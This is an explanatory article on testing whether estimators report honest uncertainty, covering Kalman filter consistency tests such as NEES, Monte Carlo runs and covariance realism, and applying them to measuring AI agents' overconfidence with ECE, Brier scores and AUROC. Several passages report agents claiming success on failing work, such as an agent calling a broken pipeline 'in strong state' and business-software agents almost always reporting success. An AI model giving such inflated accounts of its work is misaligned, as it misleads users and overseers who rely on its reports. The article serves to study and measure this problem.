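# Detecting overconfident internal estimates in deployed AI agents

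## Background: how an estimator reports its own error

An estimator infers something it cannot observe directly, such as a ship's position or the cause of a software fault, from incomplete or noisy evidence. Its current best guess is the estimate. Many estimators also give a figure for how wrong that guess may be, called the reported uncertainty, which can be inaccurate even when the estimate is reasonable. An estimator is overconfident when it reports less uncertainty than its errors warrant, and conservative when it reports more. Spacecraft have carried estimators of this kind since the Apollo programme, and navigation engineers have developed ways to detect overconfident ones. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and mostly run on language models, now raise the same problem.

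An estimator's reported error matters because a system that acts on an estimate also acts on how sure it is. For example, a navigator who estimates that the ship is three kilometres from the rocks, give or take five, posts a lookout and is likely to find out in time if the estimate is wrong. With a margin of only a hundred metres, the navigator would see no need for a lookout and would be unlikely to discover the same error in time.

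AI agents can report confidence in work that is failing. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research tasks, describes an agent that was trying to improve a method that trains other systems through trial and error. The agent wrote that its "Pipeline is in strong state" when the trained system was scoring about 17, against 3,395 for the existing method. Agents in these tests tended to blame poor results on settings or short training time, and spent hours tuning something broken. They would have lost little time if they had stopped to check the first bad result.

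### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Most navigation systems estimate position with a Kalman filter, an algorithm Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter alternates between predicting a state and correcting the prediction with a measurement. As it runs, it updates a variance, P, which is its estimate of its own expected squared error. When the filter estimates several quantities at once, P is a covariance matrix, but one dimension is enough to show how the filter works.

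For example, a filter might estimate the position of a cart on a straight track. Its last estimate was 40 m, with a variance of 3 square metres, and its motion model predicts that the cart will roll forward 10 m. The filter adds variance to account for whatever the model leaves out, such as wheel slip. This added variance is the process noise, Q, which is 1 here. A range sensor, whose errors have a variance R of 1, then reads 53 m.

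| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the position | old estimate + modelled motion | 40 + 10 = 50 m |
| Predict the variance | old P + Q | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Take the innovation | measurement − prediction | 53 − 50 = 3 m |
| Predict the innovation's variance | P + R | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Compute the gain, K | P / (P + R) | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |
| Correct the position | prediction + K × innovation | 50 + 0.8 × 3 = 52.4 m |
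| Correct the variance | (1 − K) × P | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

The innovation is the difference between the sensor's reading and the filter's prediction of it. The gain is the fraction of that difference the filter adds to its prediction. Here it is four fifths, because the prediction's variance is four times the sensor's. The innovation of 3 m is unremarkable, since its variance of 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 m. The new variance, 0.8, is smaller than the prediction's or the sensor's, as expected when two independent sources of information are combined.

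If the filter again predicts 50 m, but with a variance of 0.25 instead of 4, the gain falls to 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 50.6 m. If the cart is actually at 53 m, the first filter is now off by 0.6 m and the second by 2.4 m, though both started from the same wrong prediction and received the same reading. The second filter still reports a typical error of less than half a metre. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, describe the limiting case: as the predicted variance P approaches zero, so does the gain, and measurements stop affecting the filter's estimate.

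This is why NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) puts an accurate covariance first on its list. The filter needs it to compute a suitable gain and to reject unsuitable measurements. The results of a failed filter can include an aircraft losing the ability to land or to fly through heavy traffic, according to *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a US Navy report for safety engineers.

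### Where the reported variance comes from

The variance rows of the table use neither the sensor reading nor the predicted position. If the sensor had read 90 m, the innovation would have been 40 m, about eighteen times its expected spread, and the corrected estimate would have jumped to 82 m, but the filter would still have reported a variance of 0.8.

This is a general property of the textbook linear filter. Carpenter and D’Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, NASA's handbook on the subject, note that the covariance calculation "does not depend on the measurement history", so an engineer can compute all the gains before launch and store them in a table. P is calculated from the starting variance, Q, R and the equations for motion and measurement. All of these are assumptions, and the calculation does not check whether they are right.

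An engineer can usually find R by taking sample readings from the sensor beforehand. Q is harder, as Welch and Bishop explain, because nobody can directly observe the process that the filter is estimating, and designers often choose a value by trial. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, an early report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a similar problem in tracking missiles and determining spacecraft orbits, where precise statistics for the starting conditions and the noise are often unavailable. Cantone and Chirkis write that the covariance "reflects the opinion of the filter" about its accuracy, and that Q reflects the designer's confidence in the model. But the filter calculates that "opinion" from the designer's confidence.

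What the error really is requires a separate calculation. Heffes (1966), working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, derived an equation for the actual error covariance of a filter built on wrong assumptions about its starting variance, process noise or measurement noise. For a single correction in one dimension, the actual variance afterwards is

(1 − K)² × (actual variance of the prediction) + K² × (actual variance of the sensor).

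If the actual variances equal the assumed ones, 4 for the prediction and 1 for the sensor, the formula gives 0.8, matching the filter's report. If the prediction's actual variance is 25, because the wheels slip far more than the designer allowed for, the result is 1.64, about twice what the filter reports. If instead the prediction's variance is 4 as assumed but the sensor's is 9, the corrected estimate has a variance of 5.92, over seven times the reported figure and worse than the prediction before correction. The formula needs the actual variances. An engineer can suppose values for them to calculate the effect of a particular modeling error, but a running filter has only the assumed values.

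Real vehicles rarely obey linear equations, so most navigation systems use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces nonlinear equations with straight-line approximations taken at its current estimate. The filter's covariance therefore depends on an estimate that may be wrong, and Carpenter and D'Souza say that one can at best hope for the covariance to match the real error approximately.

Even so, the handbook reports dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era and well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights without a failure ever attributed to an extended Kalman filter. It attributes this record to the practices that developed around the equations. Its foreword warns that engineers who apply the filter without first analysing its covariances, typically in detailed simulations, risk overconfidence in operation.

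### A coding agent and its estimates

A learned agent is a system that gets its behaviour from training and acts over many steps. A typical example is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. The agent puts its chance of success at 72% before starting, 78% partway through, and 92% once the patch is finished, when it comments that the fix is correct and complete. A further review, with instructions to look for bugs, still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

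In their set-up, separate agents built on the same model as the coding agent supplied these figures. It is simpler to picture one coding agent that both writes the fix and rates it. Such an agent has beliefs about the code base, such as which file raises the error, which method is missing and whether anything else calls that method. It also has a belief about whether the fix works. "Belief" here means only something the agent treats as true in its outputs and actions. All of these beliefs are estimates, because the agent has seen only the files it opened and the output of the commands it ran.

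The agent also receives something like measurements. If it expects a test to pass and the test fails, the mismatch is analogous to an innovation. But these signals can be scarce where they matter. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in a company's business software. A wrong field name immediately produced an error message, but a breach of company policy usually produced no signal, and the agent almost always reported success whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. The paper suggests that training on code rewards programs that run, so the agent learns to treat running as success. This explanation is plausible, but the observation alone does not establish it.

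A statement such as "92% likely to work" is usually checked for calibration, which is a different check from the one used for a variance. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and her other percentages hold up in the same way. One dry day after a 70% forecast doesn't show that she is miscalibrated, just as the single failed patch doesn't show that 92% was the wrong number to give. Checking calibration takes a record of many cases. The corresponding property for filters is consistency, which means that the reported variance agrees with the actual size of the errors. Engineers check it with a chi-square test on the squared errors.

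A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, she could do this by saying 30% every morning, which wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Her forecasts also need to be higher on the days when it rains. Researchers call this discrimination, and commonly score it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5 on average.

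### Whether stated confidence governs action

A Kalman filter uses its reported uncertainty, P, to compute the gain, which determines how far the next measurement moves the estimate. A filter that reports a small variance therefore gives new measurements little weight, whether or not that variance is accurate. When a language model writes "92%", the number is more text, and it takes experiments to find out whether it affects what the model does next. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that little is understood about how models generate such scores. They might use the probability of the answer's words, or a richer evaluation of whether the answer fits the question.

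Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found models whose stated confidence did not govern their decisions. The models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, a penalty given in the prompt. Answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models still answered nearly every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 and above, but its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding changed almost nothing.

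Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but still chose it. These cases are only illustrations, and the reports came from separate queries, not from the run in which the model moved. In broader measurements, they compared each move with the best one given the position decoded from the model's internal activity. They again found a gap, which narrowed after the model reasoned. The size of this gap is uncertain because the measurements depend on a fitted model of gpt-oss-20b's preferences, which predicted fewer than half of its moves on new cases.

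There is good evidence on the other side. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered confidence inside Gemma 3 27B. They recorded the model's internal activity on questions where it was more and less confident, took the difference, and added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high one, so something inside this model does act rather like a gain. This differs from the model's stated confidence, although stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested.

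A later experiment separates the two signals further. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, and only then let them choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. In the four models that answered without a reasoning stage, the ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. When the models rated themselves in words, discrimination between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, often little better than chance. With the probabilities the models assigned to their answer options, after rescaling, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence can therefore predict what a model will do and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, so the coding agent's 92% might mainly indicate that it is about to submit the patch.

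The link between stated probabilities and decisions seems to be tighter in stronger models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that needs no access to a model's internals. If the stated probability contains everything about the unknown that the model uses in deciding, then someone who already has that probability should learn nothing more about the truth from seeing the decision. In medical diagnosis tasks the decisions did carry extra information, so the stated probabilities were incomplete, though only slightly for the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the forecasting of social science experiments. For the best models, one stated probability gave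 over 90% of the predictive power that they could extract from all the other answers together. Weaker models changed their decisions when the same problem was presented as a bet instead of a threshold.

These results do not directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who used different models and a different task. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions and leave other kinds of task to future work, but a coding agent makes hundreds of choices in a row, many of them long after it last stated a probability.

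An operator can make a model's choice to answer or abstain follow its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues did this by applying the λ/(1 + λ) rule to the confidence each model stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the scores of all ten models they list. GPT-5-nano's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

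## Consistency: testing reported uncertainty against known error

A filter is consistent when its errors average zero and their actual covariance equals the covariance it reports. If e is the error, meaning the true state minus the estimate, the two conditions are

E[e] = 0 and E[e eᵀ] = P,

where E[ ] denotes the average over all the ways the noise could turn out. In one dimension, the second condition says that the average squared error equals the reported variance. Both conditions involve the true state, so engineers usually test them in simulation, where they know it.

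Statisticians use the word differently, calling an estimator consistent if it converges on the true value as measurements accumulate. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) points out that this definition does not suit a system whose state keeps changing. Li, Zhao and Jilkov (2002), in *Estimator's Credibility and Its Measures*, recommend the term "credibility" to avoid confusion, but navigation papers commonly still use "consistency".

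### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy depends only on the size of a filter's errors, not on the uncertainty it reports. Suppose a drone carries two filters, one using a camera and one using radio signals. The camera filter has a typical error of 1 m but reports a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The radio filter has a typical error of 5 m and reports a standard deviation of 5 m. The camera filter is more accurate, but only the radio filter is consistent, because its reported standard deviation matches its typical error.

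If the camera filter places the drone 1 m to the side of a mast, that distance is five of its reported standard deviations, which implies a collision chance of less than one in three million. The distance is really only one standard deviation, so the chance is about one in six. An operator relying on the radio filter would know to keep the drone well away. Comparing the filters by root-mean-square error, the usual measure of accuracy, would not reveal the problem because, as *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) notes, that measure ignores the uncertainty the filter reports.

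### Normalized estimation error squared

The standard test of consistency measures each error in units of the reported uncertainty. The normalized estimation error squared, or NEES, is

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e.

For a single state, the normalized estimation error squared is e²/P, where e is the error and P is the variance the filter reports. If the reported variance is 0.8 square metres, an error of 2 m scores 5. With several states, the inverse covariance also accounts for correlations between errors. If the filter reports that two errors are positively correlated, a pair with opposite signs scores higher than a pair of the same magnitudes with the same sign.

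For a consistent filter, the average NEES equals the number of states, n. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023) shows this by converting the error e into a vector b = P^(−1/2) e with n components. If e has mean zero and its actual covariance is P, then b has mean zero and covariance P^(−1/2) P P^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. Each component of b therefore has variance 1, so its square averages 1, and NEES = b₁² + … + bₙ² averages n.

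The argument so far does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are also Gaussian, each component is an independent standard normal variable. The sum of the squares of n such variables follows, by definition, the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, which has mean n and variance 2n.

When a filter is not consistent, the average becomes

tr(P⁻¹Σ) + μᵀP⁻¹μ,

where Σ is the actual covariance of the errors about their mean, μ is their mean, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In one dimension this is Σ/P + μ²/P. The cart filter described earlier, which reported a variance of 0.8, would average about 2 with the slipping wheels and 7.4 with the poor sensor. A steady bias of 0.9 m would add another 1. A high average therefore shows that something is wrong but does not distinguish a bias from a covariance that is too small.

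### The Monte Carlo test

Engineers can't judge a covariance well from one error, so they use the Monte Carlo method, running a simulation many times with fresh random noise. In each run, a simulator generates a true path and noisy measurements. The filter processes the measurements, and the engineers compute the NEES at a chosen time from the error and the reported covariance. They then average the scores over all the runs and compare the result with the range expected of a consistent filter.

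The chi-square distribution gives that range. For N independent runs of a consistent filter, the sum of the scores has N × n degrees of freedom. With two states and 50 runs, that is 100 degrees of freedom, and the sum lies between 74.2 and 129.6 in 95% of cases. Dividing by 50 gives a range of about 1.48 to 2.59 for the average. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (Walsh, 2024) uses an acceptance region of this kind to compare filters for the US Navy. If a filter's stated standard deviation is half the true value, its stated variance is a quarter of the true variance, so its average score is about 8 and it clearly fails. If the stated standard deviation is twice the true value, the average is about 0.5 and the filter fails as too conservative.

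With a single run, the 95% range for two states is 0.05 to 7.38, and the filter that reports half its true standard deviation would fall outside it only about 40% of the time. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) warns against judging consistency from one run and gives bounds of 1.68 to 4.7 for ten runs and three states. Even with 50 runs, a two-state filter whose stated standard deviation is 10% too low averages 2.47 and passes about two times in three. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to about 1.88 to 2.13, and the same filter would almost always fail.

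Engineers usually repeat the comparison at every time step, so even a consistent filter will fall outside the range at about one step in twenty. They also need a simulator, which *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes as a high-fidelity model of the real system, with the nonlinearities and other imperfections that the filter's tuning has to compensate for. If the simulator and the filter share a wrong assumption, the filter can pass the test and still be overconfident on a real vehicle. The foreword to Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook lists Monte Carlo analysis among the Apollo- and Shuttle-era tools that have "seemingly been lost in time".

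### A deep-space navigation filter

The method is still in use, however. In *Fully Multiplicative Attitude and Orbit Determination for Deep Space Navigation*, Ganganath and Servadio (2026) simulated a spacecraft that navigates by sighting stars and planets. They compared two filters, each tracking errors in 21 quantities, including the craft's orientation, position and velocity. One was an extended Kalman filter, which relies on straight-line approximations. The other was an unscented Kalman filter, which passes a set of sample states through the full nonlinear equations and calculates the covariance from their spread.

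Ganganath and Servadio ran each filter 100 times with 0.5-second steps and 100 times with 60-second steps. They compared the spread of the errors across runs with the standard deviations that the filters reported, rather than calculating NEES. With 0.5-second steps, the reported standard deviations matched the spread for both filters. With 60-second steps, they still matched for the unscented filter, but the extended filter's errors spread well beyond its reported covariance. The extended filter's final position error was 14.0 km, compared with 0.30 km for the unscented filter.

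The extended filter started with an uncertainty of 35 km along each axis, so its position estimate did improve, and its error alone would not have shown that its covariance was wrong. Both filters used the simulation's equations of motion and had the same noise settings as each other, so the difference came from how they handled nonlinearity. Comparing spreads does not test the first condition of consistency, because the spread is measured around the average error and a bias common to all runs would not affect it. The study also reports total errors and a score based on innovations, both of which a bias would raise.

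### Covariance realism for Aqua and Aura

Engineers can also test a filter on a real vehicle if they later get data showing where the vehicle was. NASA does this for Aqua and Aura, two satellites in low Earth orbit, because it uses their predicted positions and covariances to help assess the risk of collisions. A covariance that is too small can make a dangerous approach look safe, while one that is too large causes false alarms that take up the operations team's time. Engineers in this field call the agreement between such a covariance and the actual prediction errors covariance realism.

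Lilly-Salkowski, in *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-squared Statistic*, describes tests on 91 days of data from late 2015, leaving out days when a manoeuvre had spoiled the prediction. Each day the software projected the orbit and its covariance 47 hours ahead. By the end of those 47 hours, new tracking data had produced a better estimate of the satellite's position, which served as the truth. NASA required this estimate to be within 20 m of the true position, while the predictions were typically off by about 200 m. The score was the NEES for three position components, so its ideal average was 3.

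| Filter settings | Aqua: mean prediction error | Aqua: mean score | Aura: mean prediction error | Aura: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 205 m | 3.29 | 195 m | 2.23 |
| Less assumed measurement noise | 184 m | 9.88 | 183 m | 7.99 |
| Process noise added | 193 m | 7.59 | 185 m | 5.79 |

The original filter looked nearly consistent for Aqua and conservative for Aura, but it assumed far more measurement noise than the tracking data showed. Lilly-Salkowski cut the assumed noise. For velocity measurements from ground stations, for example, it fell from 5 cm per second to about 0.5. The predictions improved, but the covariances shrank much more than the errors, which Lilly-Salkowski calls "false confidence". Aqua's good original score had depended on the exaggerated noise.

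A change to the atmospheric drag model had the opposite effect on Aura. Its score moved closer to 3, but only because the prediction errors had grown to match the oversized covariance. A good score alone therefore doesn't show that a filter has improved.

Adding process noise only partly corrected the scores. Lilly-Salkowski notes that the errors varied much more from day to day than the reported uncertainty did. The tuning target may also be partly responsible. It required the error in each direction to exceed the reported standard deviation on about half the days, but Gaussian errors would exceed a correct standard deviation on only 32% of days. A filter that meets the 50% target reports less than half the true variance and would score about 6.6 on average, close to the final scores.

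### What the average can hide

A filter can report too little uncertainty in one direction and too much in another and still have the right average score. Chen and colleagues found this when they simulated tracking an object in two dimensions. One filter had the correct noise settings. Another had a measurement noise setting about 40% too low along one axis and nearly three times too high along the other. Both filters had an average NIS, the version of the score that compares innovations with their predicted spread, of 2, as a consistent filter should. The variance of the scores was 4 for the correct filter and about 5.75 for the other, so Chen and colleagues propose checking the variance as well as the mean.

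Some faults barely affect the variance of the scores either. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (Forsling, Julier and Hendeby, 2024) gives an example with two states. The filter reports the correct variances, 8 and 2, but reports zero covariance between the errors when the actual covariance is 1. The average NEES is still 2, and a histogram of the scores looks like the chi-square distribution. Yet for one combination of the two states the actual variance is 25% higher than the filter reports, and for another it is 25% lower. The variance of the scores would be 4.25 instead of 4, and detecting that difference would take thousands of runs.

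As a remedy, they average the matrix of normalized errors, b bᵀ, over the runs instead of reducing each run's result to a single number. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of this average are the highest and lowest ratios of actual to reported variance in any direction. For a consistent filter, both should be close to 1.

Average NEES is also a poor measure of how inconsistent a filter is. According to Li and colleagues, it penalizes overconfidence far more than excess caution, because a score can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. A few bad runs can therefore dominate the average. They propose a "noncredibility index", which averages ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between each run's NEES and the NEES that the correct covariance would give. A filter that reports half the correct standard deviation scores about +6, and one that reports double scores about −6. With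 two states, their average NEES would be 8 and 0.5.

### Errors that are not Gaussian

The chi-square bounds depend on the errors being Gaussian, although the expected average is n even when they are not. If a filter's errors are usually small but occasionally very large, the average score varies more between batches of runs than the bounds allow, so a consistent filter can fail the test. In an example with strongly non-Gaussian errors, Li and colleagues found that a chi-square test on 500 runs rejected an estimator with the correct variance and accepted one whose reported variance was about one and a half times too large.

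*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) reports the same difficulty with machine-learning models that predict quantities. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) recommends estimating the range by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the recorded errors. Bootstrapping needs at least 100 cases, and about 1,000 for some heavy-tailed distributions.

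An exact test is available when the filter itself describes its uncertainty as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves. Such a filter is useful in a city street, for example, where signals reflect off buildings and the measurements are consistent with several separate positions. Ahmed, Burks and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Consistency Tests for Gaussian Mixture Filters using Normalized Deviation Squared Statistics*, start from the same kind of score,

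q = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the true state, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the whole mixture. If x comes from one particular bell curve, q follows a generalized chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a weighted sum of squared normal variables whose means need not be zero. The overall distribution of q is the sum of these distributions, each multiplied by the weight of its bell curve. Software can then calculate the threshold that a consistent filter would exceed in only, say, 1% of cases.

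In a simulated street, a filter with the correct model scored 18.56 across 15 well-separated time points, below the 1% threshold of 28.84. Another filter wrongly assumed that the position halved at every step before random motion was added. It scored 15.54 across four time points, above its threshold of 12.26. The ordinary chi-square thresholds, about 30.6 and 13.3, would have led to the same conclusions here. But in another of the paper's examples, where the mixture had widely separated peaks, the scores did not resemble a chi-square distribution at all.

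Adding scores from several times can make the calculation very large. With five bell curves at each of ten times, the exact distribution has 9,765,625 terms, and Ahmed and colleagues keep only those with the largest weights. The test also flags only scores that are too high, so a filter that overstates its uncertainty passes. Because the score measures distance from the overall mean, it can miss serious errors. If a filter gives two likely positions on opposite sides of a building and the vehicle is midway between them, the score is close to zero even though the filter assigns that position a very low probability.

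### Consistency and calibration

Consistency compares the reported size of errors with their actual size, while calibration compares reported frequencies with actual ones. The two are closely related for a continuous quantity such as position. If the errors are Gaussian, a consistent filter's error in any one state variable is within two reported standard deviations about 95% of the time, which an engineer can check by counting.

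Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" for both kinds of check. Pernot divides each prediction error by the uncertainty the model reported and tests whether the squares of the results average 1. This is the NEES test for a single state, which Pernot calls average calibration. In one set of 13,885 molecules, a neural network's predictions of the energy binding the atoms together scored 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. But when Pernot sorted the molecules by mass, the reported uncertainties appeared too large for lighter molecules and slightly too small for heavier ones. Testing subgroups takes more data because, as *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) notes, each subset gives a weaker test than the full set.

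Many of a coding agent's beliefs, such as which file raises an error, are either right or wrong, so their error has no size to compare with a stated uncertainty. Counting how often the agent is right can still reveal a fault. If an agent gives every patch a 50% chance of working and only 10% work, its stated probability is too high. Scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, then dividing the squared error by the variance, would miss this. The error is always 0.5 in size and the variance of a 50% event is 0.25, so the ratio is always 1, however many patches fail.

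An evaluator can still use the design of the Monte Carlo test. The agent attempts many tasks and states its confidence in each result, and the evaluator compares those figures with the results of tests the agent could not see. However, a simulator can repeat the same journey with fresh noise, whereas an agent's tasks differ in kind, so averages can mislead. For example, an agent might state 80% confidence in every patch and succeed on 95% of small fixes and 65% of large ones. If half the tasks are large, its stated confidence matches its overall success rate, but it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on large fixes.

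## How far AI agents' confidence departs from their results

An AI agent has no single measure of uncertainty like a filter's covariance, which engineers can score against known errors. An evaluator has to choose what to treat as the agent's reported uncertainty, then compare it with the agent's record of success and failure. Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 find overconfidence, ranging from a few percentage points to more than seventy, depending on the model, the task and when the evaluator measures confidence.

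### What can serve as an agent's reported uncertainty

The simplest measure of an agent's confidence is a number that the model states when asked, such as "85% likely to be correct". This works with any model, including those whose developers give outsiders access only to the text. The wording of the question matters, because an agent might reasonably be 90% sure that its next search will find something useful but only 30% sure that it will ever find the answer.

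Token probabilities are a second source. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers summarise these probabilities with measures such as perplexity, which is 2 if the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Such measures reflect uncertainty about wording, which can be high even when the meaning is certain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a model that could answer either "Paris" or "It's Paris". Wording can also be predictable when the content is wrong, as when an agent writes a fluent sentence about a test result it has misread.

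An evaluator can also run the same task several times and measure how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. Eight runs use about eight times as much compute as one. Agreement is also hard to define for actions such as code patches, because two patches with no lines in common can behave identically, while a one-character difference can change what a patch does. Even when agreement is clear, it shows only that the model's answers are repeatable, since a model that misunderstands the task in the same way every time will give consistent but wrong answers.

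Finally, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that probes can separate questions with no answer from questions that a larger model could answer, a difference that output probabilities alone do not reveal. A probe requires access to the model's internals and examples with known outcomes. It also measures what a researcher can extract from the model, which may differ from what the model would state or act on.

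These signals can disagree sharply. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on finished web research tasks, using the discrimination score on which 0.5 is chance. For the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on a set of Chinese-language questions, the last stated confidence scored 0.86 and the last step's perplexity scored 0.49. Stated confidence also usually beat agreement among eight runs, but on Humanity's Last Exam the best agreement measure scored higher for both models compared (0.82 to 0.74 for GLM-4.7). *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found signs that the relationship between token probability and agreement changes from one set of questions to the next, which would rule out a fixed conversion between them.

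### Expected calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each, and finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

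ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated probability of success and y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A lower score is better. It can be calculated without grouping the estimates into bins.

The standard name for the discrimination score described earlier is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence estimates, so subtracting 20 points from every estimate would not change it.

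The table shows four imaginary agents that each attempt ten tasks and succeed at five.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on every task | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% on every task | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% on the five successes, 85% on the five failures | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| D | 80% on five tasks, of which four succeed; 20% on the other five, of which one succeeds | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

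Agent A is calibrated, but its estimates are useless for telling its successes from its failures, like those of the forecaster who says 30% every morning. Agent C has the worst calibration error of the four, but anyone who knew how its estimates related to its results could catch every failure by checking all the results it rated below 90%. Agent B is overconfident, and its estimates don't separate its successes from its failures either. It is the closest to what studies of coding agents have found.

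The Brier score combines both properties. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating successes from failures, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. That term is 0.25 when half the tasks succeed. Agent D has no penalty and a reward of 0.09, so its score is 0.16. Agent C has the maximum reward of 0.25 but a penalty of 0.36, so its score is 0.36, which is worse than agent A's.

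ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five bins of 20 points each, all of agent C's predictions would fall into one bin and its ECE would drop from 0.45 to 0.40. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method ranks best.

### Confidence before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated each model's chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work began, this agent could explore the code. It then saw the run so far at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch, either in the ordinary way or with instructions to look for bugs. It had read-only access throughout, so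 it couldn't run the tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After, looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident at both points. Their estimates also barely distinguished patches that worked from patches that didn't. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with the difficulty of the task.

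For each model, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after an ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers become more confident when a patch looks plausible. On one task, in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it didn't know the exact name of a setting that the fix depended on. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, and the patch failed. But with only 100 tasks and few successes, none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

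The estimates made during the work show that calibration can improve without any gain in discrimination. GPT's average estimate fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters, and its ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both points because its confidence dropped about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail. Claude's average fell to 17%, ten points below its actual success rate.

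Asking the reviewer to look for bugs had a similar effect on GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones. Estimates fell more for broken patches than for working ones with Gemini (18 points versus 5) and Claude (16 versus 8), which suggests that the search found some real faults. Those differences are not individually significant either.

Consulting several models would not have solved the problem. An estimate above 50% counted as a prediction of success. By that measure, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

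### Confidence during web research

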